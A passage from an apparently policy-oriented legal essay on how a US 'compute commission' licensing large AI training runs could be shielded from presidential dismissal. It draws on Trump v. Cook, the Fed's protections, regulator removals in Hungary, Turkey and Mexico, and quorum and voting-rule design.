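The governors also share their most important power, setting interest rates, with people the president does not appoint. The committee that sets rates has 12 votes, seven held by the governors and five by representatives of the regional banks. A president who controlled four governors would have a majority on the Board but only a third of the votes on interest rates.

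The Board sets its own budget and does not depend on Congress for annual funding. The original 1913 act let it charge its costs to the regional banks.

Investors provide a further protection that is not in the statute. If they believe a president is removing governors to get lower interest rates, they may expect more inflation and demand a higher return on long-term government debt, so the removals could raise borrowing costs instead. A German investor site's *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026) cites market observers who expect a weaker dollar and higher long-term yields if Trump removes Cook. But it also cites a report that markets have already priced in most of this risk, which would weaken the deterrent.

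A compute commission could copy some of this:

| Protection at the Fed | Could a compute commission copy it? |
|---|---|
| Seven members with staggered 14-year terms | Yes, but members could still be out of office long before their terms end |
| Removal only "for cause" | Probably not, after *Slaughter* |
| A budget outside annual appropriations | Yes, for example through a levy on large data centres |
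| Votes for members whom the president does not appoint | Doubtful, and AI companies should not vote on their rivals' training runs |
| A costly market reaction to a dismissal | No |

Long terms give officers little protection without the removal clause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in his majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that if a president can dismiss an officer at will, the end of the term is only "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor".

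A separate budget is easier to copy, though Roberts has treated it inconsistently. In *Seila Law* he counted the consumer bureau's outside funding against the bureau because it reduced the president's influence. In *Cook* he cited the Fed's control of its own budget as a reason to protect the governors more strongly.

Markets would probably react least when a compute commission most needed them to. Government bond prices depend little on who may train a particular model. If a president dismissed a commissioner to get a friendly company its licence, that company's shares might even rise.

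### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

President Biden appointed Cook to the Board in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. In June 2021, before she joined the Fed, she took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and stated that it would be her principal residence for at least a year. Fourteen days later she took out a $540,000 mortgage on a property in Georgia and made the same statement about it. Lenders often charge less for a mortgage on a principal residence, and knowingly making a false statement to a lender can be a crime.

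On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter to the attorney general accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. Less than half an hour later, Trump wrote online that she "must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter saying that she might have made false statements and had shown at least "gross negligence". No president had tried to dismiss a governor since Congress created the Fed in 1913.

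Cook denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her with a crime. Her lawyers call the matter an "inadvertent error" and point out that she described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents, according to KSAT's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026).

Pulte's role illustrates Justice Gorsuch's worry about a president who controls many agencies at once. Since *Collins v. Yellen*, the president has been able to fire the housing agency's director at will, and in 2025 Pulte, as that director, supplied the accusation against a member of a protected agency. A president who wanted to remove a compute commissioner could similarly search the files of other agencies, such as the tax authorities, for evidence.

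Cook sued on 28 August. Twelve days later a district judge ordered the Fed to keep her in office, and the appeals court refused to stay that order. The government then asked the Supreme Court for a stay. The Court had granted one against Slaughter within months of her dismissal, but it postponed its decision on Cook until after a hearing in January 2026. Cook therefore stayed in office for the nine months the justices took to decide.

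Cook also benefited because the Federal Reserve did not act on her dismissal. Justice Samuel Alito described the Board and its chair, Jerome Powell, as parties "who never attempted to effectuate her removal". At the National Labor Relations Board, by contrast, staff cut off Gwynne Wilcox's accounts.

### What the five justices decided

Roberts wrote for a majority of five, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. They rejected three of the government's arguments. Roberts thought each one would have turned for-cause protection into something close to at-will employment.

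The government argued first that only the president can judge whether there is cause. Roberts agreed that, short of impeachment, only the president can decide to remove a governor, but held that courts can review whether his reason counts as cause under the statute. The government had already conceded that a court could intervene if the president gave no reason. A court must interpret the word "cause" to decide whether a reason qualifies.

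The second argument was about what "cause" means. The government argued that it covered any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence", but not a policy disagreement. Cook argued that it covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job, so her earlier mortgages could not count. Roberts rejected both readings. He required a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The question is whether the conduct shows the governor is unfit for the office or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

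Roberts feared that under a lower threshold, any past mistake could become a pretext for dismissal. Governors would know this and might vote differently. Commissioners who decide on training licences might too, but Roberts based the threshold on the Fed's "unique historical status and role". So even if another agency's removal clause survived, a court might decide that "cause" protected its members less than it protects Fed governors.

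The third argument was that courts cannot keep a dismissed official in office during a lawsuit and can at most award back pay later. Roberts answered that judges have historically been able to protect the person holding an office until another court settles who is entitled to it. If they could not, a president could keep a governor out for years without a good reason. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Supreme Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

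The majority then decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook notice and a chance to respond. The statute does not mention either. But the Court had written in 1901, and again in *Shurtleff* in 1903, that both are essential when an officer serves a fixed term, and Roberts presumed that Congress had legislated with that rule in mind. Thomas called the rule a stray remark that had decided neither case. He pointed out that Congress had expressly required notice and a hearing for members of the labor board a month before it restored the Fed's removal clause in 1935.

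Roberts required only that a governor get an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so. A written exchange may be enough. Trump's social media post did not meet this standard. Because the rule depends on a valid limit on removal, it would not help compute commissioners whom the president can dismiss at will.

*Cook* did not clear Governor Cook of wrongdoing or rule out mortgage fraud as cause for removal. The majority did not have the mortgage documents and did not address the facts. Justice Kavanaugh stressed in a concurrence that whether Trump may lawfully remove her remains undecided, and a footnote in the majority opinion allows the president to try again.

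Unlike in *Wilcox*, the majority in *Cook* did not compare the harm to each side, because it thought the government's arguments would probably fail. Justice Jackson would have denied the stay on the harms alone. She saw a grave risk to the economy if a president could intimidate the Fed, and no real injury to the president from waiting. Her approach, like Kagan's in *Wilcox*, would let a court consider the danger of an unsafe training run, but no other justice joined her opinion.

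### Cook since June 2026

The White House tried again within six weeks. On 5 August its deputy chief of staff, Dan Scavino, notified Cook that Trump was considering her removal and gave her until 26 August to respond (CBS News, *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*, 2026). He claimed a "distinct nexus" between care in financial matters and a governor's duties, closely following the Supreme Court's wording. Cook denied "intentional wrongdoing" in a letter released on the evening of the deadline (Volkova, *Cook denies 'intentional wrongdoing' as Trump seeks ouster*, 2026).

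In a memorandum dated 7 October, Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to investigate the allegations and report whether there was cause. Roberts had used the same phrase for a panel that President Taft convened before dismissing two customs appraisers, which he cited as an example of more process than the law requires. Trump's committee consists of Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, the acting head of the government's ethics office. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reported that the committee planned a closed four-hour hearing on 5 November, two days after the congressional elections.

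The committee later moved the hearing to 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Meanwhile, the two sides jointly asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

In mid-November Cook refused to attend the White House hearing. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee a façade for "a predetermined decision", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). He wanted Hassett removed from the committee and the rules on sharing evidence changed. White House officials had already warned Cook that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. In late November she was still a governor and was publicly calling for higher interest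 rates, which Trump opposes.

The procedure has given Cook time. By 14 December, 131 days will have passed since the August notice, longer than most of the large training runs for which Epoch AI gives a duration. But the White House chose much of that delay. It originally gave her only three weeks to reply in writing, and a president in a hurry could probably decide soon after such a deadline. The same right might delay a compute commissioner's dismissal past one vote on a licence, but it could not protect the commissioner throughout a 90-day run.

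Roberts did not require a neutral panel either. Trump chose all three members, and he makes the final decision. If he dismisses Cook after the hearing, she can return to court, where a judge would have to apply the substantial threshold to evidence for the first time. Replacing her would also be harder than when he first tried. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, WSOC-TV's *The Latest* reported, so from January they can block his nominee in the Senate.

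### Why training licences have no First Bank

The government had not challenged the Fed's removal clause, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether it was constitutional. Thomas argued in dissent that the clause was invalid, and the majority answered him. Roberts relied on history, starting with the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791. The government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private shareholders. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, which followed in 1816. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, after a series of financial panics.

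Roberts accepted that the Fed is much more powerful than either early bank, but he thought it was enough that the Fed follows the principle behind them, "that monetary policy should not be subject to political interference". Alexander Hamilton had argued for private directors because the mere suspicion of political manipulation could ruin the bank's credit.

Thomas replied that the two banks had provided banking services and had no power to regulate anyone. Roberts answered that they had acted as a watchdog over state banks. The early banks do resemble the Fed in purpose and independence, but much less in their legal powers, and the Court decided *Slaughter* on the basis of legal powers. The Fed's designers also did not see themselves as continuing an American tradition. One of them, Paul Warburg, admired the German central bank and compared American banking before the Fed to that of the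 Medicis.

This comparison is loose, which might encourage the sponsors of a compute commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era bodies when it considers other removal clauses. To use that approach, the sponsors would need to point to an early federal institution that did a comparable job outside the president's control.

No founding-era body comes close to a commission with a veto over AI training runs, but the First Congress did set up a body to judge new technology. Under the Patent Act of 1790, the secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general decided which inventions deserved a patent. The president could dismiss all three, so this precedent would support presidential control.

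The sponsors could rely on the principle instead of the institution. Hamilton wanted directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and a president who could approve a friend's training run before an election would face such a temptation. That is a good policy argument, but much the same argument applies to broadcasting licences or competition law, and the *Slaughter* majority refused to accept a sensible reason as enough for Congress to protect officials from removal.

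To win a second exception, the sponsors would also probably need the votes of both Roberts and Kavanaugh, unless another justice changed sides. They were the only justices in the majority in both cases. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* voted with them to protect Cook, while the other four justices in the *Slaughter* majority dissented in *Cook*. Kavanaugh's concurrence relied on the long coexistence of central-bank independence with Article II, and on the turmoil that would follow if the Court cast doubt on that independence. A new compute commission would have no such history, and no financial system would depend on its independence.

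Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the ruling for the Fed was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. She asked how history can support both "a categorical rule and a carveout" and whether it might justify other exceptions, and she wrote that the Court had not answered. Her questions do not mean that she wants more exceptions, since she had joined the rule in *Slaughter* and thought the majority had settled the Fed's status too quickly. A later Court could just as well resolve the tension by narrowing the Fed's protection.

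Congress could also imitate the First Bank more closely by chartering a corporation with private shareholders to own large data centres and rent them out. Thomas quoted Hamilton's defence that the bank's rules would "only concern the disposition of its own property". Similarly, the corporation could refuse to host a dangerous training run, as any landlord might, without enforcing a law against anyone. This is probably the closest that AI oversight could come to the original tradition.

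But a developer the corporation turned away could use its own chips. The refusal would be a veto only if the corporation owned nearly all the computing power suitable for frontier training, and its directors would then hold a dangerous concentration of power. If Congress instead banned large training runs elsewhere, someone would have to enforce the ban against private companies, and that enforcement would again be executive power.

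### Putting the veto inside the Fed

If a new commission cannot have the Fed's protection, Congress might try giving the veto to the Fed's governors, who already have statutory removal protection, long terms and a separate budget. A president who dismissed a governor over a training licence would also risk disrupting the bond market.

The Supreme Court seems to have foreseen this kind of manoeuvre. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the ruling covers the Fed "as currently structured and with its existing enforcement authorities". He added that the majority was not suggesting that Congress could give it further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Granting permission to train an AI model has little to do with setting interest rates, though the footnote does not forbid such powers outright.

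If an activity's effect on the economy were enough to justify putting its regulator in the Fed, Congress could move almost any regulator there, and *Slaughter* would have little force. Supporters could argue that AI affects employment and prices, which the Fed has a duty to consider, but oil drilling, immigration and farming affect them too.

Some of the Fed's existing powers are hard to connect with monetary policy. For example, it can set the fees that banks charge shops for debit-card payments and ban individuals from working in banking. Barrett asked whether each of these powers needs such a connection or whether the Court just allows the Fed to keep the powers it has. The second approach could not cover a training veto, because that power would be new.

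If a developer successfully challenged the veto, a court could delete the governors' removal protection and keep the Board's powers, as the Supreme Court did with other agencies in earlier cases. That would expose interest rates to political control for the sake of AI regulation, so judges would have good reason to cancel the veto instead. Large runs could then go ahead without a licence. A court could also leave the veto with the Board but let the president direct how the governors use it, which would defeat the purpose of giving it to the Board.

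Giving the Fed a veto over large training runs would be risky for the Fed even if judges accepted the plan. A president's main reason to want compliant governors is now to get lower interest rates. The veto would add a second reason, and it would give companies worth trillions of dollars a reason to lobby over every appointment. Trump's order on independent agencies exempts only monetary policy, so the White House could still demand to review the Fed's rules for training runs. The governors would also need to hire engineers who could assess an AI developer's safety tests. The plan seems unwise because it would endanger the one removal protection that has survived, and the veto probably wouldn't survive anyway.

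### Pressure without a dismissal

A president can put pressure on officials without trying to remove them. In January 2026 Powell, then the Fed's chair, disclosed that he was the subject of a criminal inquiry into the renovation of the Fed's buildings. According to a reader's letter to the Los Angeles Times (Arnaud, 2026, *Letters to the Editor*), the Justice Department dropped the inquiry after a member of Trump's party threatened to derail the next chair's nomination.

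If that account is right, the removal clause had nothing to do with how the inquiry ended. Trump needed the Senate to confirm his nominee, and at least one Republican was willing to use that as leverage. A compute commissioner under investigation might not have that help, because the president may not need anything from the Senate at the time. Opening an inquiry also requires no "cause" under a removal clause, and it can cost an official a lot in legal fees even if prosecutors never bring charges.

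Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, succeeded Powell as chair in May 2026. Trump wanted lower rates, but on 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise them. Warsh had signalled in August that a rise was likely. KSAT reported that Trump and some of his advisers blamed the other members of the committee. In October the committee voted ten to two to leave rates unchanged, and Cook was one of the two who wanted another rise.

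These votes suggest that choosing the chair gives a president only limited control over a body whose other members keep their seats. They are also some evidence that Cook did not change her position to save her job. But inflation was a serious concern at the time, so the votes do not show what the committee would do if the economic arguments were more evenly balanced.

In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel of the University of Maryland used archival records to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. To separate pressure from ordinary contact, he used the well-documented case of Richard Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates while Arthur Burns chaired the Fed. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8%, and he found no clear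 benefit to economic activity.

The exact figure depends heavily on one episode and on Drechsel's assumption that pressure at other times worked similarly. But Nixon influenced Burns without dismissing him, so a removal clause can leave a good deal of political pressure in place.

Pressure on a compute commission would be even harder to measure. Economists have decades of monthly figures with which to study interest rates and prices after a president has pressured the Fed. A commission might decide only a handful of licence applications a year, each involving a different model. If it approved one training run too quickly after a call from the White House, its published decision might not show whether the cause was pressure or an honest mistake.

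## Protected regulators in Hungary, Turkey and Mexico

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can protect few regulators besides the governors of the Federal Reserve. Other countries' constitutions leave more room for removal protection. In Hungary, Turkey and Mexico, the law once protected certain regulators from dismissal except on narrow grounds. All three governments still got rid of regulators they did not want, without proving that any of them had done wrong.

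| Country | What gave way | Majority it took | Cost from a court or outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2011 | The term, when a new office replaced the old one | Two-thirds of parliament | An adverse EU ruling 27 months later, and reportedly compensation |
| Turkey, 2018–2021 | The removal rule | Three-fifths of parliament and 51% of voters for a new presidential system, then no vote on each dismissal | A falling currency, and a court ruling in 2024 |
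| Mexico, 2024 | The regulators themselves | Two-thirds of both chambers and most state legislatures | None from a court |

### Hungary replaces the office

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. Parliament could end the term early only by a two-thirds vote and only on a few grounds, such as a conflict of interest, a criminal conviction, a false declaration of assets or more than 90 days without doing the job.

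In 2011 Jóri clashed with Viktor Orbán's government over questionnaires that asked citizens for their political opinions. Verfassungsblog's *Making Infringement Procedures More Effective* (2014) explains that the forms carried barcodes that could link the answers to named people. In June Jóri ordered the responsible agency to destroy the data, and the agency took him to court.

The case was still pending when a new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012. One of its transitional provisions ended the supervisor's term that day, and a new data protection authority took over his tasks and files. Parliament had chosen the supervisor, but the prime minister now nominated the head of the authority and the president of the republic appointed him. Orbán nominated Attila Péterfalvi, who got a nine-year term. According to Verfassungsblog, the court then dropped the case about the questionnaires,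 and by 2014 Péterfalvi had not tried to enforce Jóri's order.

The government may not have reorganised the office because of the questionnaires. It replaced the members of the election commission and the media board in much the same way, and it removed the president of the Supreme Court on the theory that his court had become a new institution. Whatever the motive, the government no longer faced an official who wanted the data destroyed.

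The two-thirds rule for dismissing a supervisor was no obstacle to Orbán because his coalition already had that majority. Parliament had adopted the new constitution by 262 votes to 44, out of 386 seats. Dismissing Jóri also required cause, which Orbán lacked, but changing the constitution required only the same two-thirds vote.

### The ruling of 2014

EU law required every member state to have a data protection authority that acted "with complete independence". The European Commission sued Hungary for breaking that rule, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in *Commission v Hungary* (2014).

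Hungary argued that independence meant freedom from instructions while doing the job, so it did not matter who led the new authority as long as it had that freedom. It also argued that a state that could choose the form of its regulator could change the person in charge. The EU judges replied that freedom from instructions is not enough, because an official who knows that the government can cut short his term may start doing what it wants without being told. They called this "prior compliance". Justice Sutherland reasoned similarly in *Humphrey's Executor*, but the EU judges applied the reasoning to abolishing an office as well as to dismissing its holder.

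The EU Court of Justice accepted that Hungary could reorganise its regulator. But the new authority had essentially the same tasks as the old supervisor, so Hungary had to make transitional arrangements for Jóri to serve out his term. The government argued that he had said he was unwilling to lead the new authority, but he had never officially resigned. Hungary also could not rely on the fact that its constitution had ended his term, because a member state cannot use its own constitution to justify breaking EU law.

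Jóri did not get his job back. The judgment came 27 months after he left, when less than six months of his original term remained. The court declared that Hungary had broken the law and ordered it to pay the legal costs. A fine would have required a second lawsuit, according to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary* (2014).

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* concluded at the time that Jóri should be reinstated. But Péterfalvi now had a protected term too. Hungary had argued that removing him to make room for Jóri would repeat the offence, so the judges should dismiss the case. They refused, but left Hungary to work out how to comply. Verfassungsblog compared Hungary's argument to that of a child who kills his parents and then asks for mercy as an orphan, but conceded that Hungary had a point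 about the remedy.

Péterfalvi said in a Mandiner interview, *Jogszerűen nem tud elmozdítani a székemből Magyar Péter* (2026), that the government reached a settlement with Jóri. By his account, Jóri received practically all the pay and benefits for his remaining three years, and the Commission then considered the matter closed. Péterfalvi has an interest in how people see the affair, but Hungary had already reached a similar arrangement with senior judges it had illegally forced to retire early, paying them to give up any claim to their old posts. *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai* (Jóri, 2026) describes Jóri as Hungary's last data protection commissioner and says his career in that role ended on the last day of 2011.

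The government went ahead with abolishing the post despite a warning. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, notes that a research institute had told the government that abolition would lead to a lawsuit, which the government would lose.

### The ruling now protects his successor

Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and his successor, Péter Magyar, demanded that Péterfalvi resign. Magyar called him one of the old government's biggest puppets, according to Népszava's *Péterfalvi Attila azt állítja, ő nem pezsgőzött Orbán Viktorral*. Péterfalvi refused. HírTv's *Erre hívta fel a figyelmet Péterfalvi Attila* (2026) reported that he had received another nine-year term in 2020, so he could stay until 2029. He told Mandiner that the judgment in Jóri's case protects him even against a constitutional amendment. He also denied serving Orbán, and mentioned an 8-million-forint fine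 his authority had imposed on a marketing company working for Orbán's party.

Magyar has a two-thirds majority too. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6 for an amendment to remove the president of the republic, Tamás Sulyok, according to CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). By then the new government had removed many other heads of institutions. But Péterfalvi was still in office on 1 October, when he presented an award (Ancsy, *Ligeti Miklós kapta idén a NAIH díját*, 2026). This may be because EU law does not protect the Hungarian president's term in the way it protects a data regulator's. If the ruling did restrain Magyar, it has helped Péterfalvi more than it helped Jóri, whom he replaced. But the government might also just have had other priorities.

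### Turkey changes the removal rule

From 2001 the governor of Turkey's central bank had a five-year term, and the government could dismiss him early only on narrow grounds, such as taking outside work that the law prohibited. In January 2017 parliament approved constitutional amendments to create a presidential system. They received 339 of 550 votes, nine more than the three-fifths needed to hold a referendum, and 51.4% of voters accepted them that April. When the new system took effect in July 2018, a decree removed the five-year term from the central bank law, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to appoint and dismiss the governor by decree.

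Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors in under two years. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main interest rate at 24%, and said that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut it. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the rate by more than four percentage points at his first meeting. Erdoğan dismissed him too, in November 2020, after the Turkish lira had fallen to record lows. Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the rate to 19%. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

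When markets reopened after Ağbal's dismissal, the lira fell by as much as 15%. The fourth governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the interest rate to 14% by the end of 2021. Official annual inflation reached 85.5% in October 2022. Energy prices rose steeply worldwide that year, so the dismissals do not account for all of it, but few countries had inflation nearly as high. Erdoğan changed course only after he won re-election in May 2023, and by March 2024 the central bank had raised the rate to 50%.

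In a ruling published in June 2024, Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled provisions of the 2018 decree that had allowed the president to dismiss a central bank governor before the end of the term, and it gave parliament a year to respond. Almost five years had passed since Çetinkaya's dismissal, and he did not return to the bank.

Investors reacted against the dismissals much faster than judges did, but Erdoğan did not reinstate Ağbal even after the lira fell 15%. A compute commission could not count on markets to react even that strongly if its members were dismissed.

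### Mexico abolishes the regulators

Mexico had written the independence of several regulators into its constitution. One of them, the competition commission, had seven members with staggered nine-year terms. Candidates had to pass an examination before the president could nominate them. Only the Senate could remove a member, by a two-thirds vote and for serious misconduct.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador thought Mexico's independent regulators were expensive and served private interests. Leaving seats empty was one way to weaken them. The transparency institute, which enforced the right to see government documents, lost its quorum in April 2023 and could not decide cases for almost five months, until the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four members. In February 2024 López Obrador proposed abolishing the regulators, and Congress abolished them under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum.

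The amendment passed the Chamber of Deputies by 347 votes to 128 and the Senate by 86 to 42. With all 128 senators voting, 86 was the smallest number that made two-thirds. Most state legislatures then approved it, and it took effect in December 2024. It abolished seven bodies, although not all of them had the same degree of constitutional autonomy:

| Abolished body | Who took over its work |
|---|---|
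| Transparency and data protection institute | Mainly the anti-corruption ministry |
| Competition commission | A new antimonopoly commission attached to the economy ministry |
| Telecommunications institute | The government's digital agency and a new commission within it |
| Energy regulator and oil and gas regulator | The energy ministry and a new commission under it |
| Social policy evaluation council | The national statistics institute, which is still autonomous |
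| Education evaluation body | The education ministry |

Most of the powers went to the executive branch. Sheinbaum's government did not need to persuade or replace the old commissioners, because their jobs no longer existed. As in Hungary, the ruling party had enough senators to remove a commissioner but would also have needed to prove misconduct. Abolishing the commission required additional votes outside the Senate, but no proof of misconduct.

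No court could reverse the decision, because seven weeks earlier another constitutional amendment had barred judges from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada requires each country to have a competition authority and a telecommunications regulator, which may be why those two jobs went to new commissions and not to a minister's staff. Still, the new commissions have much weaker guarantees than the bodies they replaced.

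### Laws and practice at central banks

These three cases are not a fair sample, because when a removal clause works, there is no dismissal to report. Central banks allow a broader comparison, since nearly every country has one and many give its governor some legal protection.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored central bank laws from 0 to 1 on 16 features, including the governor's term and the rules for dismissal. To measure independence in practice, they counted how often the governor changed. Turnover ranged from 0.03 changes a year in Iceland, or one about every 33 years, to 0.93 in Argentina, or one about every 13 months.

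In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no such link, but high turnover went with high inflation. This suggests that a statute is a poor guide to a regulator's actual independence where governments often ignore or change the law. Turkey had three changes in the three years from 2019 to 2021, a rate slightly above Argentina's average over four decades, though measured over a much shorter period.

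Turnover doesn't capture pressure on governors who keep their jobs by obeying. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, measured pressure directly, using country reports from two commercial research firms to track reported government pressure on 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. In an average year, about one bank in ten faced such pressure, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Some of these banks had strong legal independence. Inflation tended to be higher where there was pressure.

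Neither study can establish causation. High inflation may lead a government to dismiss its governor, so turnover could be a result of inflation as well as a cause. Politicians who respect limits on their power may both write a strong central bank law and leave the governor alone, in which case the law itself might contribute little. Binder's measure also depends on what analysts hear about, so it would not capture private threats or governors who comply before anyone threatens them. To measure the effect of a removal clause, one would want similar countries that adopted it more or less at random, but governments don't adopt laws that way.

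### A compute veto where the constitution allows protection

Even if a country's constitution lets its legislature protect the members of a compute commission from dismissal, that protection would depend heavily on how many votes the head of government has. A simple majority, which a prime minister normally has, can repeal a protection written into an ordinary statute. A clause in the constitution is harder to change, but Orbán and Sheinbaum both had enough votes to amend their constitutions. Such a clause would help most in a country where amendments need the opposition's support.

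Even a government with enough votes to amend the constitution needs time to do it. Mexico's amendment took more than ten months from proposal to publication, whereas Erdoğan could dismiss a governor overnight. Ten months is longer than any training run is likely to last, and in that time protected commissioners could keep refusing a friendly company's dangerous run, or license a rival's run and let it finish. Jóri's lawsuit also took time, but that delay helped the government because he was already out of office. A compute commission therefore gains more from a rule that slows a dismissal than from a court that might condemn it two years later.

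A drafter should also expect the government to replace the commission instead of dismissing its members. The statute could turn the EU judges' demand for a transitional arrangement into a clause: "If another body takes over the licensing of training runs, the members shall serve out their terms on that body, and their decisions shall remain in force." A government could still repeal this clause, but it could not evade it just by renaming the commission. In the EU, a dismissed member could rely on the Hungarian ruling itself only if EU law required the compute commission to be independent, as it does for data protection authorities.

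If the legislature abolishes the commission, as Mexico's did, but keeps the licensing requirement, a minister may inherit the power to refuse a rival's training run. The statute could instead end the requirement if the commission is abolished. That would deny the government a veto of its own, but it would also reward a president who abolished the commission to let a friend's reckless run go ahead.

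Strong protection can also keep a bad appointee in office. If a head of government filled the commission with loyal members and then lost an election, those members could keep blocking training runs by companies that supported the new government. Magyar accuses Péterfalvi of this kind of loyalty, and Péterfalvi denies it. A long protected term makes him hard to remove whether or not the accusation is true.

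## What can still protect a commission whose members can be dismissed

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the members of a licensing commission immediately, but he normally needs the Senate's consent to replace them. Most of the protections Congress can still put in a compute statute depend on that difference. The Congressional Research Service lists three: a quorum, a supermajority vote and Senate confirmation. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules Congress sets for agencies. A drafter could add limits on party membership, a separate source of funding and a default rule for applications the commission cannot decide. Several of these protections make a wrongful approval harder, but they do much less to prevent a wrongful refusal, and some make a wrongful refusal easier.

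### How long it takes to appoint a majority

Staggered terms delay a president's control of a commission if he waits for the terms to expire. If a commission has five members and one term ends each year, he gets a majority of his own appointees at the third vacancy, two to three years after taking office. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, work through the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, where a term ends every June. A president who took office in January 2017 and inherited five commissioners from the other party would have waited until June 2019 for a majority.

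More generally, suppose a commission has 2*k* + 1 seats and a term ends every *s* years. The president needs *k* + 1 vacancies to appoint a majority. The first comes within *s* years of his inauguration and the last comes *k* × *s* years after the first. If *k* × *s* is at least four, he cannot get a majority within one term just by waiting.

| Seats | One term ends every | Length of each term | Vacancies needed | Wait for a majority |
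|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | year | 5 years | 3 | 2–3 years |
| 7 | year | 7 years | 4 | 3–4 years |
| 5 | two years | 10 years | 3 | 4–6 years |
| 7 | two years | 14 years | 4 | 6–8 years |

The last row is the Federal Reserve's design, but five members with ten-year terms would also outlast a one-term president.

These figures assume that everyone serves a full term, but each early resignation brings the president one seat closer to a majority. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC under Biden, gave up her seat a few weeks after Trump chose a new chair in 2025. Rebecca Slaughter said in August 2026 that outgoing chairs have long resigned this way, although no law requires it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Communications Act Could Give FCC Commissioners Firmer Legal Footing Than Slaughter* (2026).

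Dismissals are much quicker. Suppose three of the five commissioners usually oppose the president and two support him, and the statute copies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's voting rule, under which two votes can be enough. If he dismisses two opponents, his two supporters can outvote the third that same day, and the Senate has no say in it.

### Fixing the number of votes

Congress can block that manoeuvre by fixing in the statute the number of votes a licence needs, however many members are in office. If every licence needs four votes, the president cannot secure one through dismissals alone. The president has to find four people willing to approve the run and get the Senate to confirm any newcomers among them. A rule requiring "four-fifths of the members in office" would leave the manoeuvre open, because a single remaining commissioner could approve a run.

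The quorum needs the same treatment. Bednar and Phillips (2026) compared 76 commissions in *Commission Quorums* and found that almost half have no quorum or voting rules in their statutes. Under the traditional common-law rule, a majority of the members makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. But commissions often adopt looser rules when their statutes set none, and courts have been inconsistent about whether the common-law rule binds them. The FTC's founding statute, for example, does not expressly set a quorum (JD Supra, *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?*).

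After Trump dismissed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, the agency interpreted its statute as letting the remaining member act alone. The last member of a compute commission could claim the same power unless the commission's statute set a quorum and barred the commission from changing it.

A commission can also avoid its own voting rules by delegating decisions to staff. Broadband Breakfast reports a widespread view that *Slaughter* changes little at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), because its chairman, Brendan Carr, already does much of his most important work through the agency's bureaus. If a compute commission let its licensing director approve runs, the president could get a run approved without the votes of four commissioners. The statute should therefore require the commissioners to vote on every run above the threshold.

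If no more than three members may come from one party, a four-vote rule also prevents the president's party from approving a run on its own. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about supermajorities in general, but warns that they can leave an agency slow or unable to act. Two members can also block a rival's run by refusing to vote for it, just as two of the five keyholders could under multiparty control.

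### When a president wants the commission to work

A quorum requirement can discourage dismissals if the president needs the commission's decisions. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, doubts that Trump will dismiss Anna Gomez, the agency's only Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast, her departure would leave the FCC without the three members it needs to change its broadcast ownership rules, which Chairman Brendan Carr wants to do. Levin thinks Trump is more likely to get a third Republican confirmed first. So the quorum might protect Gomez only until the Senate confirms that third Republican.

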